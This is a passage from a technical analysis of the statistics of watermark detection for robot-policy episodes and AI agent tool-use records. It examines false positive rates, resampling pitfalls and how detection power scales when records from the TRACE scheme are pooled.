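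The way the FPR changes with group size helps to identify the cause of the error. A constant bias large enough to produce the 2.0% would be about 0.27 per episode, and it would raise the FPR for groups of 16 to about 11%. A standard deviation of 1.13 instead of 1 would give 2.0% at every group size. The measured rates therefore suggest that most of the error comes from too wide a spread, with at most a small bias. Too wide a spread is less harmful than a bias because the FPR would stay close to 2% in larger groups. The same spread would matter more at a stricter nominal FPR, raising a rate of one in a million to about 14 in a million.

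### What resampled groups can test

The agreement in 165 of 168 combinations is weaker evidence than it looks. Liu and colleagues repeatedly drew groups at random from a recorded pool of episodes, rather than running a separate audit for each group. Random draws are nearly independent of each other even if the episodes in the pool are linked.

Suppose that every episode in an audit shares the same camera position and lighting, which gives their scores a correlation of 0.05. With μ = 1, 16 episodes and a threshold of 2.33, the true rates over many audits, each with its own conditions, would be a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 3.9%. Resampling groups from a single typical audit would instead give estimates of 96% and 0.9%, because the shared conditions shift every group's score by the same amount and so add nothing to the differences between groups.

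The wrong-key test behind Liu and colleagues' strict thresholds provides little evidence about independence, because it sums scores drawn at random from a pool. If the pool's standard deviation is near 1, sums of 16 such scores will have a standard deviation of about √16 = 4, whether or not the original scores were independent. The published thresholds imply a standard deviation of about 3.9.

The resampling tests the formula's assumption that a sum of skewed episode scores is approximately normal. In the resampled groups, this approximation works well except when the groups are very small. The resampling also tests whether the formula handles the measured means and variances correctly.

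Resampling many groups can also make a small dataset look larger than it is. Liu and colleagues describe a collection of 100 episodes for π₀.₅ on LIBERO-10, which is enough for only six non-overlapping groups of 16, or one group of 64. If the detector caught all six groups, that would show with 95% confidence only that its TPR is above 61%.

Liu and colleagues compared groups of episodes from a single task with groups from several tasks, and the detection curves were nearly identical. However, the comparison was meaningful only for LingBot-VA. Its single episodes were already detected almost every time, so moderate correlation between episodes would hardly have shown in the curves.

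A better reason to expect independence under the null is that each episode has its own identifier, so its keyed noise is new. This protects against a repeated draw of the key but not against shared conditions that affect how well the detector recovers the noise. To test for those conditions, the owner would need to run separate audits on different days, robots and tasks, and compute one pooled score from each.

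### TRACE: short records of agents' actions

Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, watermark the records of AI agents that call software tools, so that a provider can recognise its agent even if a reseller edits the records and passes the agent off as another product. A record from ToolBench, a benchmark of tool use, contains only about 1.4 decisions that the detector can score, so detection requires pooling records.

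TRACE has two separate watermarks, which the paper calls channels. The selection channel applies the Gumbel-max method and its usual score to available actions instead of tokens, using the actions recorded at the previous decision as context. The tally channel uses another key to set whether one or two records of what the agent observed should follow a decision. When the number is two, the software adds a redundant record. The detector counts how often the number of records matches the one set by the key.

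For the selection channel, Gao and colleagues prove that a decision with entropy H contributes at least

1 + H/2

on average, compared with 1 under the null. Equality holds only when the agent has no real choice. For an even choice between two actions, H is 0.69 and the bound guarantees a surplus of 0.35, while the true surplus is 0.5.

They turn this bound into a number of decisions that is always sufficient. If every decision has an entropy of at least h, the miss rate is at most β once

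n ≥ 4(c + s/√β)² / h²,

where c is the threshold and s is an upper limit on the standard deviation of one decision's score. For even choices between two actions, c = 2.33 and β = 5%, this gives 556 decisions. The square-root rule needs only 70, because it uses the true surplus and a normal distribution instead of an inequality that covers every distribution with the same variance.

To pool a bundle of records, the detector adds up the selection scores of all their decisions. If the bundle has n decisions with a total score of X, the bundle score is (X − n)/√n. This is the same as pooling all tokens of several texts, so a record with more decisions has more weight.

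### Predicting the selection channel

Gao and colleagues measured the TPR at an FPR of 1% for bundles of 1, 10 and 50 ToolBench records. For the unwatermarked comparison, they used the same records with a wrong key. The TPRs for the selection channel were 0.080, 0.618 and 1.000.

The square-root rule can predict the ten-record TPR from the single-record TPR. If the variances are equal, a single-record TPR of 0.080 implies μ = 2.33 − 1.41 = 0.92. The mean pooled score for ten records is then √10 × 0.92 = 2.91, which gives a TPR of about 0.72. The single-record AUC of 0.711 instead implies μ = 0.79 and a ten-record TPR of about 0.56. The measured TPR of 0.618 lies between these two predictions. For 50 records, both predictions are above 0.999, so the measured 1.000 is consistent with both.

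The predictions differ because a single record's scores are far from normal. If a record has one decision and the chosen action had probability p, its exact TPR at an FPR of 1% is 1 − 0.99^(1/p). This is 2% for an even choice between two actions and 18% for an even choice among 20. A few decisions with many options can therefore account for most of the detections at N = 1, whereas the AUC depends more evenly on all decisions.

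The TPRs at other thresholds fit this explanation. For single records, they were 26% at an FPR of 5%, 8% at 1% and 5.1% at 0.1%. A normal curve with equal variances that matches the 8% TPR would give 23% at an FPR of 5% and 1.5% at 0.1%. At the strictest threshold, the detector finds over three times as many records as the normal model predicts.

Skewness also matters for the bundles. Ten records contain about 14 decisions, so the 1% threshold under the exact gamma distribution is 2.71 instead of 2.33. With μ = 0.92, this correction alone lowers the predicted TPR from 0.72 to 0.58.

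### Why the tally channel beats the prediction

For the tally channel, the true positive rate (TPR) rises from 0.083 with one record to 1.000 with ten. The square-root rule predicts a TPR of only 0.74 for ten records when calculated from the single-record TPR, and 0.93 when calculated from the AUC of 0.802.

The equal-variance formula fails because a watermarked tally score barely varies. The software makes every decision match the key as long as the log format allows an extra record. If all n decisions match, the bundle score is exactly √n. An unwatermarked decision matches half the time, so the null score varies as usual.

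With 14 decisions, the probability of 12 or more matches under the null is 0.65%. A watermarked bundle always has 14 matches, so it always passes this threshold. Its standardized score is √14 = 3.74, for which the normal formula with σ₁ = 1 gives a TPR of only 92%. The formula gives a lower rate because it assumes that scores vary between watermarked bundles and that some fall below the threshold by chance.

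Single records also do badly because short ones provide too little evidence. An unwatermarked record with one decision has a 50% chance of a perfect match, and that chance falls below 1% only with seven decisions. The TPR of 0.083 therefore reflects how many records are long enough and is a poor measure of the signal's strength. An investigator who used this TPR as a pilot result would plan for far too many records.

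The tally scores do follow the square-root rule when N counts decisions instead of records. Five of ToolBench's six test sets had 20 tasks and the sixth had 50. If N counts records, the rule predicts that the larger set's tally score will be √(50/20) ≈ 1.58 times the average of the others, but the actual ratio was 1.45. The larger set's records were shorter, with an average of 1.21 decisions each compared with 1.45 in the other sets, and counting decisions lowers the predicted ratio to 1.44. This close fit mainly confirms that the software made nearly every decision match.

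### When records vary or the comparison is biased

Longer records show the opposite error. In ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks in a text-based world, records have 23 to 25 decisions on average. On one set of 140 tasks, the selection channel had a pooled score of 94, or about 8 per record. With σ₁ = 1, nearly every record should pass on its own at an FPR of 1%, but only 87% did.

The cause appears to be the wide spread in scores. With a mean of 8, the single-record AUC of 0.974 implies that σ₁ is about 4, which gives a predicted TPR of 92%. Scores vary much more than they would by chance alone because some episodes end quickly or offer few real choices, while others run for dozens of steps. Pooling ten records brought the TPR to 100%.

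Gao and colleagues also applied a green-list watermark to the agent's actions for comparison. Its TPR rose from 3.0% for one ToolBench record to 56.3% for ten, whereas the square-root rule predicts 18% from the single-record TPR, or 27% from the single-record AUC. Part of the gap arises because the wrong-key scores, used as the unwatermarked comparison, averaged about −0.16 per record instead of 0, which lowers the threshold taken from them. With the average true-key score of 0.56, the rule predicts 29% for ten records if the wrong-key mean is 0, but 48% if it is −0.16. The remaining difference may arise because the scores are discrete.

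A similar bias appears in the selection channel. On the 140 ALFWorld tasks, the wrong key gave a mean pooled score of −4.5 over three runs, although the exact null distribution has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Repeated combinations of context and action that escaped deduplication could cause this. Gao and colleagues consider the shift harmless because low scores do not produce false positives, but they used the same wrong key in every run, and another key might shift the scores upwards. Checking this would require many wrong keys, as in Fernandez's tests on Wikipedia passages, which used ten keys.

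The bundles in these experiments were also resampled, 5,000 times for each size. The 150 ToolBench tasks, each run three times, could supply at most nine separate bundles of 50 records. Repeated runs of a task may also resemble each other, in which case the TPR of 1.000 for bundles of 50 is based on even less independent evidence than nine bundles would provide.
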